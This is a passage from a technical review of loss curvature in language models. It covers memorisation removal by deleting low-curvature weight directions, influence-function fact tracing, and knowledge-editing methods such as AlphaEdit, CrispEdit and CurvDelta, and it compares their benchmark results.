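An average over generic text can't easily show how much a fact depends on directions that few texts share, because averaging gives little weight to anything rare. Suppose one direction in the weights matters a little for every text, with a curvature of 0.1. Another matters only for the one text in a thousand that is about the Space Needle's city, with a curvature of 1. The average curvatures are 0.1 and 0.001, so the second direction looks a hundred times flatter than the first, even though it is ten times sharper on texts about the city.

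A very rare fact may not enter the average at all. If it comes up once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 20 million tokens probably won't include it.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, describe the same reversal in real models. Earlier studies found that the loss curves sharply around a single memorised example. But when averaged over many examples, the loss is flatter along the directions used for memorised text than along those used for general abilities. They explain that the sharp directions of different examples largely cancel. More precisely, averaging dilutes the curvature along each direction with all the texts for which that direction doesn't matter. The result is much the same, although averages of squares can't strictly cancel.

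### Splitting the weights by curvature

Most of their language experiments use OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix $W$, they computed K-FAC's two factors, $C$ for the inputs and $S$ for the output gradients, from about 20 million tokens of OLMo training data. The generic text here is therefore close to the model's training data, rather than taken from Wikipedia.

An eigenvector of $C$ or $S$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $S$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of $C$. Then

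$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad c_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j,$$

and K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along the piece $u_iv_j^T$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit sorts the pieces by this number, keeps the largest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. For example, if $S$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $C$ has 8 and 2, the four products are 24, 8, 6 and 2. They add up to 40, so with a threshold of 60% the edit keeps the first piece and deletes the other three.

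Computing this split doesn't require labelling any text as memorised, but Merullo and colleagues used memorised passages to choose where to apply it, settling on layers 23 to 25 of 32 with a threshold of 60%. They cut the matrices that feed each layer's nonlinear function, whereas ROME, MEMIT and O-Edit change the matrix after it.

Before deleting anything, they found that the flatter half of the directions at the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22 responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text than to memorised passages.

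### What the model lost

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They chose passages the model had memorised, so the score before the edit was nearly perfect. The other tests used standard questions.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
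| Completing historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Facts from memory (Relations) | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

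The two TriviaQA rows are the best evidence that the edit damaged recall in particular. The model kept 95% of its accuracy when it could read the answer on a page, so it could still understand the questions. It did worse when it had to recall the answer from its weights.

The edit damaged arithmetic even more than recall of facts. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Low-curvature directions therefore don't store only facts. Merullo and colleagues add that some of these directions could hold precise mechanisms that few texts need, rather than memorised items.

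General damage could also have lowered the scores. The edit raised the average loss on ordinary text by 0.18, which is not negligible. But Balanced Subnet, a method that learns from memorised examples which individual weights to switch off, raised the loss slightly more and left TriviaQA at 76.6% and PopQA at 77.9%. So a model can lose this much general fluency and still recall most of its facts.

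Merullo and colleagues also tested a simpler method that casts some doubt on the role of curvature: deleting small singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no text. On the 7-billion-weight model, this cut recitation to 3.0% on training passages and 17.5% on quotations, with a slightly smaller rise in loss than the curvature method. On a 1-billion-weight model, it did clearly worse on quotations, leaving recitation at 39.6% against 27.7% for the curvature method. Their benchmark tables leave the simpler method out, so we can't tell whether the loss of facts comes from removing low-curvature directions or would follow from deleting any weak part of the matrices.

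Factual recall seems to depend partly on low-curvature directions, since the edit reduced accuracy by 14–26% on questions answered from memory. That drop came from editing three late layers, which the researchers chose because editing them suppressed recitation. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used causal tests to trace factual recall to layers nearer the middle of the model, so similar edits there might remove more facts.

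### Frequent and rare facts

Merullo and colleagues also compared 26 kinds of fact. Accuracy on some of the most frequent kinds, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, rose or fell by only a few points. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives, among the least frequent kinds, fell by 78% of its original value. Dilution predicts this pattern, because a direction used by many texts gains curvature in the average and so survives the cut.

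The evidence is indirect, though. The researchers ordered the kinds of fact by how readily an earlier model, OLMo-1, had formed a linear representation of them. That ordering correlates with frequency but doesn't measure it exactly, and OLMo-1 learned from different text. Chief executives also differ from cities in ways other than frequency. For example, they change, and a personal name is hard to guess. The comparison also groups famous and obscure companies together within each kind of fact.

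CrispEdit, the method by Ikram and colleagues, confines its updates to low-curvature directions because general abilities hardly change there. If rare facts lie in those directions, the updates could damage them. An edit makes a small change to the weights instead of deleting whole pieces of them, so it won't necessarily do the same damage as deletion. Still, the facts most at risk would be those that a sample of generic text represents worst.

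An edit could score well on average and still reverse a single fact. Picozzi averaged a measure of output sensitivity over a set of reference prompts and used it to choose changes to a model's hidden states. These changes disturbed the outputs on the reference prompts less than changes chosen without the measure. But if an edit reverses one fact in a thousand and leaves the others alone, the average disturbance is small, even though the model gets that fact wrong every time someone asks for it.

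How often a text appears in the training data is also an imperfect guide to how well a model retains it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the repeated and the rare passages that Pythia models memorised from their training data. In both cases, memorisation coincided with gradients that aligned at the level of the whole passage. For the repeated passages, however, other training text pulled the weights in conflicting directions and caused forgetting, which is why those passages needed more repetitions. The study covers passages, not facts that a model can express in many wordings, but it suggests that some rare items are retained because little else competes for the same weights.

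### Starting from one fact

Researchers who trace facts back to training texts use the gradient of a single fact instead of an average gradient. Their main tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training text had slightly more weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls this analysis inherently local because it considers only an infinitesimal change in the text's weight.

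At the minimum of the average training loss, the gradient is zero. Now give one text, with gradient $g_z$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The model's weights have to move by some $\Delta$ that makes the total gradient zero again:

$$H\Delta + \varepsilon g_z = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}g_z .$$

By the first-order rule, the loss on a fact with gradient $g_q$ changes by $g_q\cdot\Delta$. The influence of the text on the fact is therefore

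$$I(z,q) = g_q^T H^{-1} g_z ,$$

and a high value means that more weight on the text would make the fact more probable.

Without $H^{-1}$, this is the plain inner product of two gradients. The correction shrinks directions in which the average curvature is high, which are those that matter to much of the training text. Suppose the first of two directions has a curvature of 100 and the second, which belongs to one fact, has a curvature of 1. The fact's gradient is $(10,1)$. An unrelated text has gradient $(10,0)$, and a text that states the fact has $(5,2)$:

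| Text | Plain inner product | With $H^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 1.0 |
| States the fact | 52 | 2.5 |

The plain product ranks the unrelated text first because both gradients are large in the common direction. After the correction, the text that states the fact comes first.

K-FAC makes the inverse affordable. For one token in each text and a single matrix, the influence becomes

$$I(z,q) \approx (k_q^T C^{-1} k_z)\,(\delta_q^T S^{-1}\delta_z).$$

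The first bracket has the same form as the numerator of $p$, the share of a ROME edit that reaches another key. Both formulas give less weight to keys that are common in ordinary text. Influence functions use generic text to subtract what facts have in common with everything else, whereas O-Edit treats the leading directions of generic text as the knowledge to protect.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It used EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but corrects the curvature estimate along each one. The inverse of the curvature can become extremely large in very flat directions, so the calculation adds a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue to all of that layer's eigenvalues.

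This addition limits what the correction can do. In units where the average curvature is 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 is multiplied by 9.9 and one with curvature 0.000001 by 10.0. Very flat directions therefore get almost the same weight, however much their curvatures differ. Correcting by the average curvature can reduce the weight of common directions, but it doesn't identify the direction that belongs to a particular fact. That information comes from the fact's own gradient.

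The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, which it rarely does. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect of leaving out one text varies with the randomness of training. Experiments are therefore needed to test how well influence functions work.

### The most influential texts often do not state the fact

Early results on facts were poor. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) warned that a few training texts with very large gradients can dominate the comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25, a word-matching search, beat the gradient method in that work. They also summarise *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500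 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and called it TrackStar. They compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, correct it for curvature, and scale it to length one so that long or unusual texts don't rank highly just because their gradients are large. When they estimated curvature from the training text alone, most of the top results still resembled the question's wording. They therefore mixed in curvature from the gradients of other factual questions, which reduced about 1,000 further components.

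They tested this on an 8-billion-weight model with 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact, they took the ten highest-scoring sentences and checked whether any of them stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on each sentence separately and averaged the ten changes in the probability of the right answer.

| How the sentences were chosen | Facts with a stating sentence in the top ten | Average change in probability |
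|---|---|---|
| Known to state the fact | (by definition) | +0.52% |
| BM25 word matching | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gradients scaled to length one | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Same, with curvature from training text | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |

Word matching found far more sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences raised the fact's probability more than twice as much. Even sentences known to state the fact had a smaller effect than TrackStar's. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they searched the model's whole training set of 365 million passages. Word matching scored 84.5% for finding the fact, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, but its passages raised the fact's probability by only 0.83%, compared with 2.11% for TrackStar's.

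The table also shows how much each correction contributes. Curvature from training text improved the search for stating sentences only slightly, from 35.8% to 39.9%, while the full method, with the other factual questions mixed in, reached 49.6%. A sample of generic text can show only what sets a fact apart from text in general, which is evidently different from what sets it apart from other facts.

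Many influential texts could help a model guess a fact but don't state it. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. A model could learn from it that the name is Ethiopian and guess Addis Ababa from that. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other influential texts were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for the question of where Cadillac began.

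The probability test has its own bias because it starts from the finished model. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may now have almost no effect, because the model already predicts it well. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why, for the most frequent facts, whose two names occur together in at least 10,000 passages, fewer of the top passages stated the fact. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of the top passages did. For rarer facts, more of the top passages matched only part of a name.

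Sindlinger and colleagues added a control that the earlier studies lacked by training a second model without the relevant text. They trained the first model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For every fact it had learned, they removed all the sentences they could find that named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. If either part had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named only that part. They trained the second model on the remaining text, starting from the same initial weights as the first.

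Of 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, the full model had learned 20.5%, or about 660. The second model failed on 261 of these, so it still answered about 60% correctly without the sentences that state them. Imperfect matching of names may explain part of this result, but it also suggests that small models get many facts right from regularities elsewhere in the text. An influential passage that doesn't state a fact is therefore not necessarily a mistake of the method.

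For each of the 261 facts that did depend on the removed text, the researchers examined the ten sentences scored as most influential. At best, 26% of these sentences named both parts of the fact, compared with 35% in a similar experiment on another corpus. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% named both parts and 66% named only one. These rates are far above chance, since 100 relevant sentences would make up only 0.002% of a pool of 5 million. TrackStar did best on facts, followed closely by K-FAC, and GradSim, the plain gradient comparison, did worst.

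Some of the errors come from scaling gradients to length one, which favours very short texts. Of the top sentences, 22% had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sentences naming one part of a fact may also be genuine causes, because the second model had lost many of those sentences too. The models were small, and Chang and colleagues found that influential texts state the fact more often in larger models and after longer training.

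### Predicting which facts an edit will break

Gradients on generic text reveal directions that many facts share, such as those a model uses to read a question or produce a city's name. To isolate one fact, a researcher needs to compare that fact's gradient with those of other facts. Even then, the comparison may pick out both the fact itself and the regularities that support the answer.

Curvature from generic text can't rank facts by itself. For a given edit $\Delta$, K-FAC estimates the damage as a single number, $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(S\,\Delta\,C\,\Delta^T)$, which is the same for every fact. To make predictions about particular facts, a researcher would need to at least run a forward pass on each one and measure how much of the resulting activity lies in low-curvature directions.

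Merullo and colleagues made this kind of prediction for whole tasks. In the layers they edited, memorised passages activated the flatter half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA science questions whose prompts supplied the relevant fact. When they deleted the flat directions, the model could no longer recite the passages but kept its accuracy on those questions. Arithmetic and TriviaQA activated the flat directions more than the OpenBookQA questions did, and performance on both declined. But the comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and it measures the effect of deleting those directions, not of editing some other fact.

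Work on single facts has used predictors that don't draw their directions from generic text. Huang and colleagues related an edit's effects to the keys and gradients of neighbouring facts, computed on the unedited model. Baser and colleagues used the hidden states of both the edited fact and the neighbouring fact.

A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers would fix the generic-text directions in advance, edit a set of facts, and predict which of several thousand held-out facts the model will then answer differently. The held-out facts should range from common to rare, and the model should answer each of them consistently before the edit. Researchers should compare the generic-text prediction with two others, one based on the inner product of each fact's own gradient and the edit, and one based on how often the fact's two names occur together in the training data. If the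 co-occurrence count predicted the changed answers just as well, the editor would have learned little from the generic-text directions beyond which facts are rare.

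## Do curvature constraints protect unrelated beliefs better?

O-Edit blocks whole output directions, whatever the input. Two later methods use generic text differently: AlphaEdit (Junfeng Fang and colleagues, 2025) blocks input directions, and CrispEdit (February 2026) blocks specific pairs of input and output directions. CrispEdit keeps a model's general abilities almost intact through thousands of edits, but it disturbs facts close to the edited ones more than AlphaEdit does. A constraint based on average curvature may also push edits towards rare facts.

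### AlphaEdit blocks common keys

ROME and MEMIT use the key covariance $C$ to make an edit respond weakly to common keys. AlphaEdit tries to make it not respond to them at all. It computes $C$ from generic text, finds the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, and lets the edit respond only to those. If $P$ is the projection onto them, the edit becomes $\Delta P$, and for a common key $k$

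$$(W+\Delta P)\,k \approx Wk .$$

In the earlier example, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is $(1,1)$. ROME's edit changed the output for the common key $(10,0)$ by about a tenth of the gap. If AlphaEdit treats the second direction as nearly absent from the text, its edit depends only on a key's second coordinate, so the output for $(10,0)$ doesn't change, while the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ shifts by the full gap. For long sequences of edits, AlphaEdit also protects the keys of past edits.

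### CrispEdit, step by step

Ikram and colleagues start from a constrained problem. They look for new weights that make the edited statements as probable as possible while hardly changing the model's behaviour on a sample of generic text:

$$\text{minimise } L_{\text{edit}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(L_{\text{cap}}(w),\,L_{\text{cap}}(w_0)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $w_0$ are the original weights, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on the generic text, $d$ is some measure of distance, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

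The obvious choice for $d$ is the difference between the two losses. For a small change $\Delta$ that difference is $g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^TH\Delta$, and the first term disappears only if training reached a minimum on this text, which it usually hasn't. CrispEdit therefore uses a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order term. Let $z_0$ be the model's original scores for the next token, $z$ the new ones and $\ell$ the loss:

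$$D(z,z_0) = \ell(z)-\ell(z_0)-\nabla\ell(z_0)\cdot(z-z_0).$$

The slope of $D$ with respect to the weights is $J^T(\nabla\ell(z)-\nabla\ell(z_0))$, which is zero at the start because $z=z_0$ there. The same difference multiplies the second derivatives of the scores, so that term is zero as well. Only the Gauss–Newton matrix is left, and for a small change

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^TG\,\Delta .$$

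Subtracting the slope also removes the text's own next word from the calculation. A language model's loss is $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y$, where $z_j$ is the model's score for word $j$ and $y$ is the next word in the text. The $z_y$ term is linear in the scores, so it cancels out of $D$, leaving the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and an edit raises its log-odds by 1, which takes the probability to 0.80. The loss falls by 0.29 if the next word is "Paris" and rises by 0.71 if it is "London", but the divergence is 0.11 in both cases. The divergence therefore counts a mistaken belief as much as a correct one, unlike O-Edit's summed gradient.

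CrispEdit doesn't enforce the tolerance $\varepsilon$ directly. It blocks the directions with the highest curvature and trains freely in the rest. It measures curvature with the same K-FAC split that Merullo and colleagues used. In the earlier example, the four pairs of eigenvectors had curvatures of

$$\begin{pmatrix}24 & 6\\ 8 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with one row for each output direction and one column for each key direction. At every training step, CrispEdit rotates the gradient of the edit loss into these coordinates, sets the blocked entries to zero, and rotates the result back. A threshold $\gamma$ determines how many entries it blocks. With $\gamma=0.6$ it blocks only the 24, which is 60% of the total. With $\gamma=0.9$ it blocks everything except the 2.

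The rotation also makes the method practical by reducing how much it has to store. A full projection matrix for one feed-forward matrix of Llama 3 8B would have about 3,400 trillion entries, while the two sets of eigenvectors and the mask together have about 280 million.

Kwon and colleagues proved that $S$ makes no difference to a ROME-style edit, but their proof assumes a fixed output change. CrispEdit has no target vector $v_*$ to fix that change. It trains the second matrices of five feed-forward layers by gradient descent on the edited statements, so $S$ can influence the output change.

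### Does a larger permitted space protect more?

Ikram and colleagues prove that CrispEdit permits every change that AlphaEdit permits, if both methods use exact null spaces and edit the same layer. Suppose a change $\Delta$ maps every key in the sample to zero. Then the layer's output stays the same on every sampled text, and so do the model's scores, so $J_i\Delta=0$ for every text $i$. The curvature along $\Delta$ is a sum of terms $(J_i\Delta)^TH_i(J_i\Delta)$, so it is zero too.

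The converse fails because a change can alter a layer's output without affecting later layers. In the matrix above, blocking the common key removes the whole left column (the 24 and the 8). CrispEdit with $\gamma=0.6$ leaves the 8 available, so it can still change the output for a common key in a direction that matters little.

The proof is less informative about the methods in practice. Ten thousand passages of Wikipedia yield far more keys than the 14,336 coordinates a key has in Llama 3 8B, so probably no useful change is orthogonal to all of them. Both methods therefore use approximate null spaces, and the size of each depends on its threshold. Ikram and colleagues argue that to leave room for edits, AlphaEdit needs a threshold so loose that the method no longer protects the model well.

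A larger space also isn't safer. If an edit doesn't respond to a key at all, the layer's output for that key stays the same however large the edit is. Zero curvature only guarantees that small changes do little harm, so predictions that look flat at the starting point can still change after a large edit, as in the earlier example where "Paris" fell from 0.99 to 0.40.

### 3,000 edits to Llama 3

The ranking of editing methods depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. Many earlier tests use teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct answer up to each token and only has to predict the next one. This reveals part of the answer and its length. Ikram and colleagues instead follow WILD, a 2025 protocol in which the model writes up to 40 tokens by itself and another language model judges the result. They score each edit both with a short template around the question ("Please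 answer the question") and with the question alone.

The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 ZsRE edits. Adam-NSCL is a 2021 method that, like AlphaEdit, projects changes away from common keys, but it trains on the edits by gradient descent, as CrispEdit does.

| Method | Reliability, teacher forcing | Reliability, free, with template | Reliability, free, question alone | GSM8K | MMLU |
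|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Unedited model) | 25.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 69.3 |
| Adam-NSCL | 98.8 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 52.7 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 69.5 |

Under teacher forcing, plain fine-tuning beats AlphaEdit by 12 points and ties with CrispEdit. When the models write their own answers, fine-tuning falls far behind both. One cause is that the fine-tuned model often keeps writing after it has answered. Asked about the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, it wrote "endangered species" over and over. The judge counts this repetition as an error, but it doesn't show up under teacher forcing.

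CrispEdit also preserved the model's mathematical ability. Each ability test used only 200 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the rise from 73.5 to 76.0 is within sampling error. The falls to 45.5 and 50.0 are much too large to be due to chance. CrispEdit took about four minutes, compared with more than seven hours for AlphaEdit.

Without the template, AlphaEdit was more reliable than CrispEdit on CounterFact (50.5% against 38.4%) and on WikiBigEdit, a newer test set (73.9% against 28.4%). With the template, CrispEdit was ahead on both (79.4% to 74.9% and 77.0% to 72.9%). CrispEdit's edits therefore depend more on how the question is put, at least on WikiBigEdit, where AlphaEdit scored about the same either way. But AlphaEdit had lower GSM8K scores, 37.5% after the CounterFact edits and 58.0% after the WikiBigEdit edits.

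The size of CrispEdit's lead partly depends on its settings. Ikram and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ to 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two sets. With 0.9 on ZsRE, reliability with the template would have been 71.2%, about the same as AlphaEdit's. They describe the preservation of abilities as reasonably robust to the threshold even at 0.5. This holds for ZsRE, but after CounterFact edits at 0.5, the GSM8K score fell to 43.5%.

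AlphaEdit's scores may depend on settings just as much. Kwon and colleagues used it to make 5,000 sequential edits to Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, which still scored 66.4% on GSM8K afterward. The runs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but AlphaEdit evidently doesn't have to reduce a Llama model's mathematical ability this much.

CrispEdit also protected a small model less well. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model's math score barely changed (58.0% before, 58.5% after), but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 48.3% to 32.8%.

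### What happened to neighbouring facts?

Good scores on MMLU and GSM8K don't show that particular facts survived. MMLU is especially insensitive, since plain fine-tuning lowered it by only 0.2 points on ZsRE while GSM8K fell by more than 20. An appendix to the CrispEdit paper has a more relevant measure, specificity:

| Method | Specificity, CounterFact | Specificity, ZsRE | Specificity, WikiBigEdit |
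|---|---|---|---|
| (Unedited model) | 89.4 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.9 | 22.9 | 36.3 |
| Adam-NSCL | 47.7 | 22.1 | 36.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.1 | 32.4 | 42.0 |
| CrispEdit | 55.2 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

CrispEdit lost 34 points on CounterFact, whose prompts concern closely related facts, although its MMLU score after the same edits fell only from 69.5% to 69.3%. Plain fine-tuning lost about 42 points on CounterFact, so the curvature constraint prevented less than a fifth of that loss. AlphaEdit prevented about half of it.

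These scores do not measure locality, because they rise after editing on WikiBigEdit, and locality can only fall. Ikram and colleagues also measured specificity only with teacher forcing, which they consider unrealistic for evaluating edits. Still, a fall from 89.4 to 55.2 is hard to reconcile with the idea that edits along flat directions leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

AlphaEdit's advantage on CounterFact more likely comes from how it makes the edit than from protecting common keys alone. Adam-NSCL also protects those keys and did no better than plain fine-tuning, so protecting them can't be the whole explanation. AlphaEdit, like ROME, changes what the model stores at the last token of the subject's name, while CrispEdit and Adam-NSCL train on the answer to the whole prompt. A model trained on the answers to many statements such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow"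 could learn to answer "Glasgow" more often whenever a prompt asks about headquarters.

Comparing CrispEdit with Adam-NSCL is a better test of curvature, since both train by projected gradient descent. CrispEdit scored 7.5 points higher on CounterFact and about 10 and 8 points higher on the other two sets. Accounting for output sensitivity therefore seems to help preserve neighbouring facts somewhat, though the two methods may differ in other settings as well.

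### CurvDelta and its guarantee

*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter version of the same idea for training a model on new skills and for unlearning. It removes the main eigenvectors of $S$ and of $C$ separately. In the two-by-two example, this blocks the top row and the left column, leaving only the 2. A permitted change must therefore both respond to uncommon keys and write in an insensitive direction.

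It also fixes a gap in CrispEdit. CrispEdit projects each gradient and then passes it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales every weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose the blocked direction is $(3,1)$ and the projected gradient is $(1,-3)$, which is orthogonal to it. Adam's first step has about the same size for both weights, so it runs along $(1,-1)$. The inner product with $(3,1)$ is then 2, so the weights move in the blocked direction after all. CurvDelta instead trains an unrestricted matrix $\delta$ and applies only its projection,

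$$\Delta W = P_{\text{out}}\,\delta\,P_{\text{in}},$$

which stays within the permitted space whatever the training algorithm does. In an unlearning test with the same projections, this improved forgetting and raised the score on retained abilities from 65.1 to 65.6, so the gap seems to cost little there.

CurvDelta comes with a bound on the change in the model's predictions. Let $\kappa_l$ be the highest curvature left in the permitted space of layer $l$. No permitted change can cost more per unit of squared size, so

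$$\text{KL divergence} \;\lesssim\; \tfrac12\sum_l \kappa_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|^2 .$$

If only the 2 is left and the squared size of the change is 0.01, the bound is 0.01.

The bound assumes that the change is small enough for the quadratic formula to hold. It also assumes that K-FAC describes the curvature correctly, which requires keys and error signals to be independent within a layer and the layers not to interact. Finally, the sample must represent what the user wants to keep. For the new skills, the sample was 256 passages of web text. Training doesn't limit the size of the change, so the value of the bound is known only after training.

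Xiao and colleagues measured how well the bound holds for CurvLoRA, a low-rank version, on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some invented authors and remember others. Across nine settings, the measured divergence in the model's predictions about the authors to be remembered was between 0.013 and 0.074, while the bound was between 0.00000001 and 0.00003. The divergence was between 2,400 and a million times the bound. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale and point out that the two numbers rise and fall together across settings. A difference in units can't fully explain the gap, because the ratio between the measured divergence and K-FAC's estimate varies about thirtyfold. The bound may help rank settings, but its value doesn't guarantee a limit on the divergence.

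### A test of CrispEdit by another group

Xiao and colleagues also tested CrispEdit, providing some independent evidence. They used it to train models on about 100,000 examples of mathematics or code rather than to edit facts. They then measured recall with TriviaQA, whose questions are unrelated to the new skills. Replay is plain fine-tuning with some ordinary text mixed in.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, after mathematics | Llama 2 7B, after code | Gemma 3 1B, after mathematics | Gemma 3 1B, after code |
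|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 35.7 | 35.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.9 | 58.1 | 22.5 | 29.2 |
| Replay | 59.8 | 58.3 | 13.9 | 32.3 |
| CrispEdit | 51.0 | 57.8 | 34.0 | 34.7 |
| CurvDelta | 58.7 | 63.1 | 32.5 | 34.5 |

On the small Gemma model, CrispEdit preserved almost all recall. On Llama 2, it prevented less than a third of the loss after training on mathematics and none of it after training on code. Replay beat both curvature methods after mathematics training on Llama 2 and scored slightly higher on GSM8K, but it did worst on Gemma.

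In the TOFU test, CrispEdit did more than plain fine-tuning to change predictions about authors the model was meant to remember. The KL divergence was 0.75 for CrispEdit, 0.62 for plain fine-tuning and 0.15 for CurvDelta. CrispEdit competes with Xiao and colleagues' own method, and they don't list it among the methods whose learning rates they tuned for mathematics and code. Training on 100,000 examples also changes a model far more than 3,000 edits would. The results show that a model can lose many facts even when its training uses CrispEdit's projection, but for these reasons they don't refute Ikram and colleagues.

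Xiao and colleagues included a control that O-Edit lacked, replacing the low-curvature directions with the same number of random or high-curvature ones. At the highest learning rate, models with either replacement lost general ability and still forgot less of what they were meant to forget. So at least for unlearning, it matters which directions are used, not only how many.

### Are edits sent to where rare facts are?

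CrispEdit trains in the kind of low-curvature directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted, so its edits might disturb the rare facts that seemed to suffer most from the deletion. This could happen in the earlier example, where one direction has a curvature of 0.1 on every text, and a second has a curvature of 1, but only on the one text in a thousand about the Space Needle's city. Suppose a new edit needs a total movement of 1 along the two directions, divided between them in any way. Without any constraint, the smallest such change is half a unit along each. If the editor blocks the first direction because its average curvature is higher, the edit has to move a whole unit along the second.

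| Change | Average cost over all texts | Cost on texts about the city |
|---|---|---|
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, no constraint | 0.0126 | 0.14 |
| $(0,1)$, first direction blocked | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The constraint cuts the average damage by a factor of 25 but more than triples the damage to the rare fact, and a benchmark of general ability would show only the improvement.

How often this happens in a real model depends on how many facts share directions with the edit. A single feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has nearly 59 million directions, and most edits probably involve few of the directions that a given rare fact uses. The facts most at risk would be rare ones whose keys and outputs resemble the edited fact's, such as the headquarters of another little-known university. CrispEdit's low specificity on CounterFact is consistent with this, but the score doesn't separate rare facts from common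 ones, so common facts could be equally affected.

Neither Ikram and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues measured whether the effect depends on how common a fact is, so their results don't resolve the conflict. Ikram and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.99 on all three sets of edits, but for each value they report only edit success and general abilities. With little extra work, one could also measure specificity at each value and group the prompts by how often their subjects appear in the training text. This would show whether blocking more directions protects rare facts or only common ones. Anyone running this test would need to account for the strength of the edits, since reliability on CounterFact with the template fell from 79.4% at $\gamma=0.9$ to 51.6% at 0.99.

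### Edits that work by shortcuts

Free generation removes the help of teacher forcing, but a model can still produce the new answer for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen output. In editing, the goal is a small change to the weights that produces a chosen word, and that objective doesn't require the model to use the meaning of the sentence.

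AlphaEdit was one of nine methods tested with negated prompts. After AlphaEdit edited Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, the model gave the new answer to 94.2% of ordinary prompts and 87.5% of negated ones. On the study's version of CounterFact, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. On Wiki-Counterfact, they were 65.4% and 4.2%, so the failure to respect negation depends on the data as well as the method.

Liu and colleagues also edited the model with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then asked for her mother language using a prompt without negation. On CounterFact, models edited with AlphaEdit still answered with the negated word 83.0% of the time.

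Darrieux spoke French, so even an unedited model could correctly complete a negated prompt ending in "is not" with "English". The scores therefore need the unedited model as a baseline, which the main results don't include. But such completions are unlikely to explain rates above 70%, because an unedited model could choose among many other languages.

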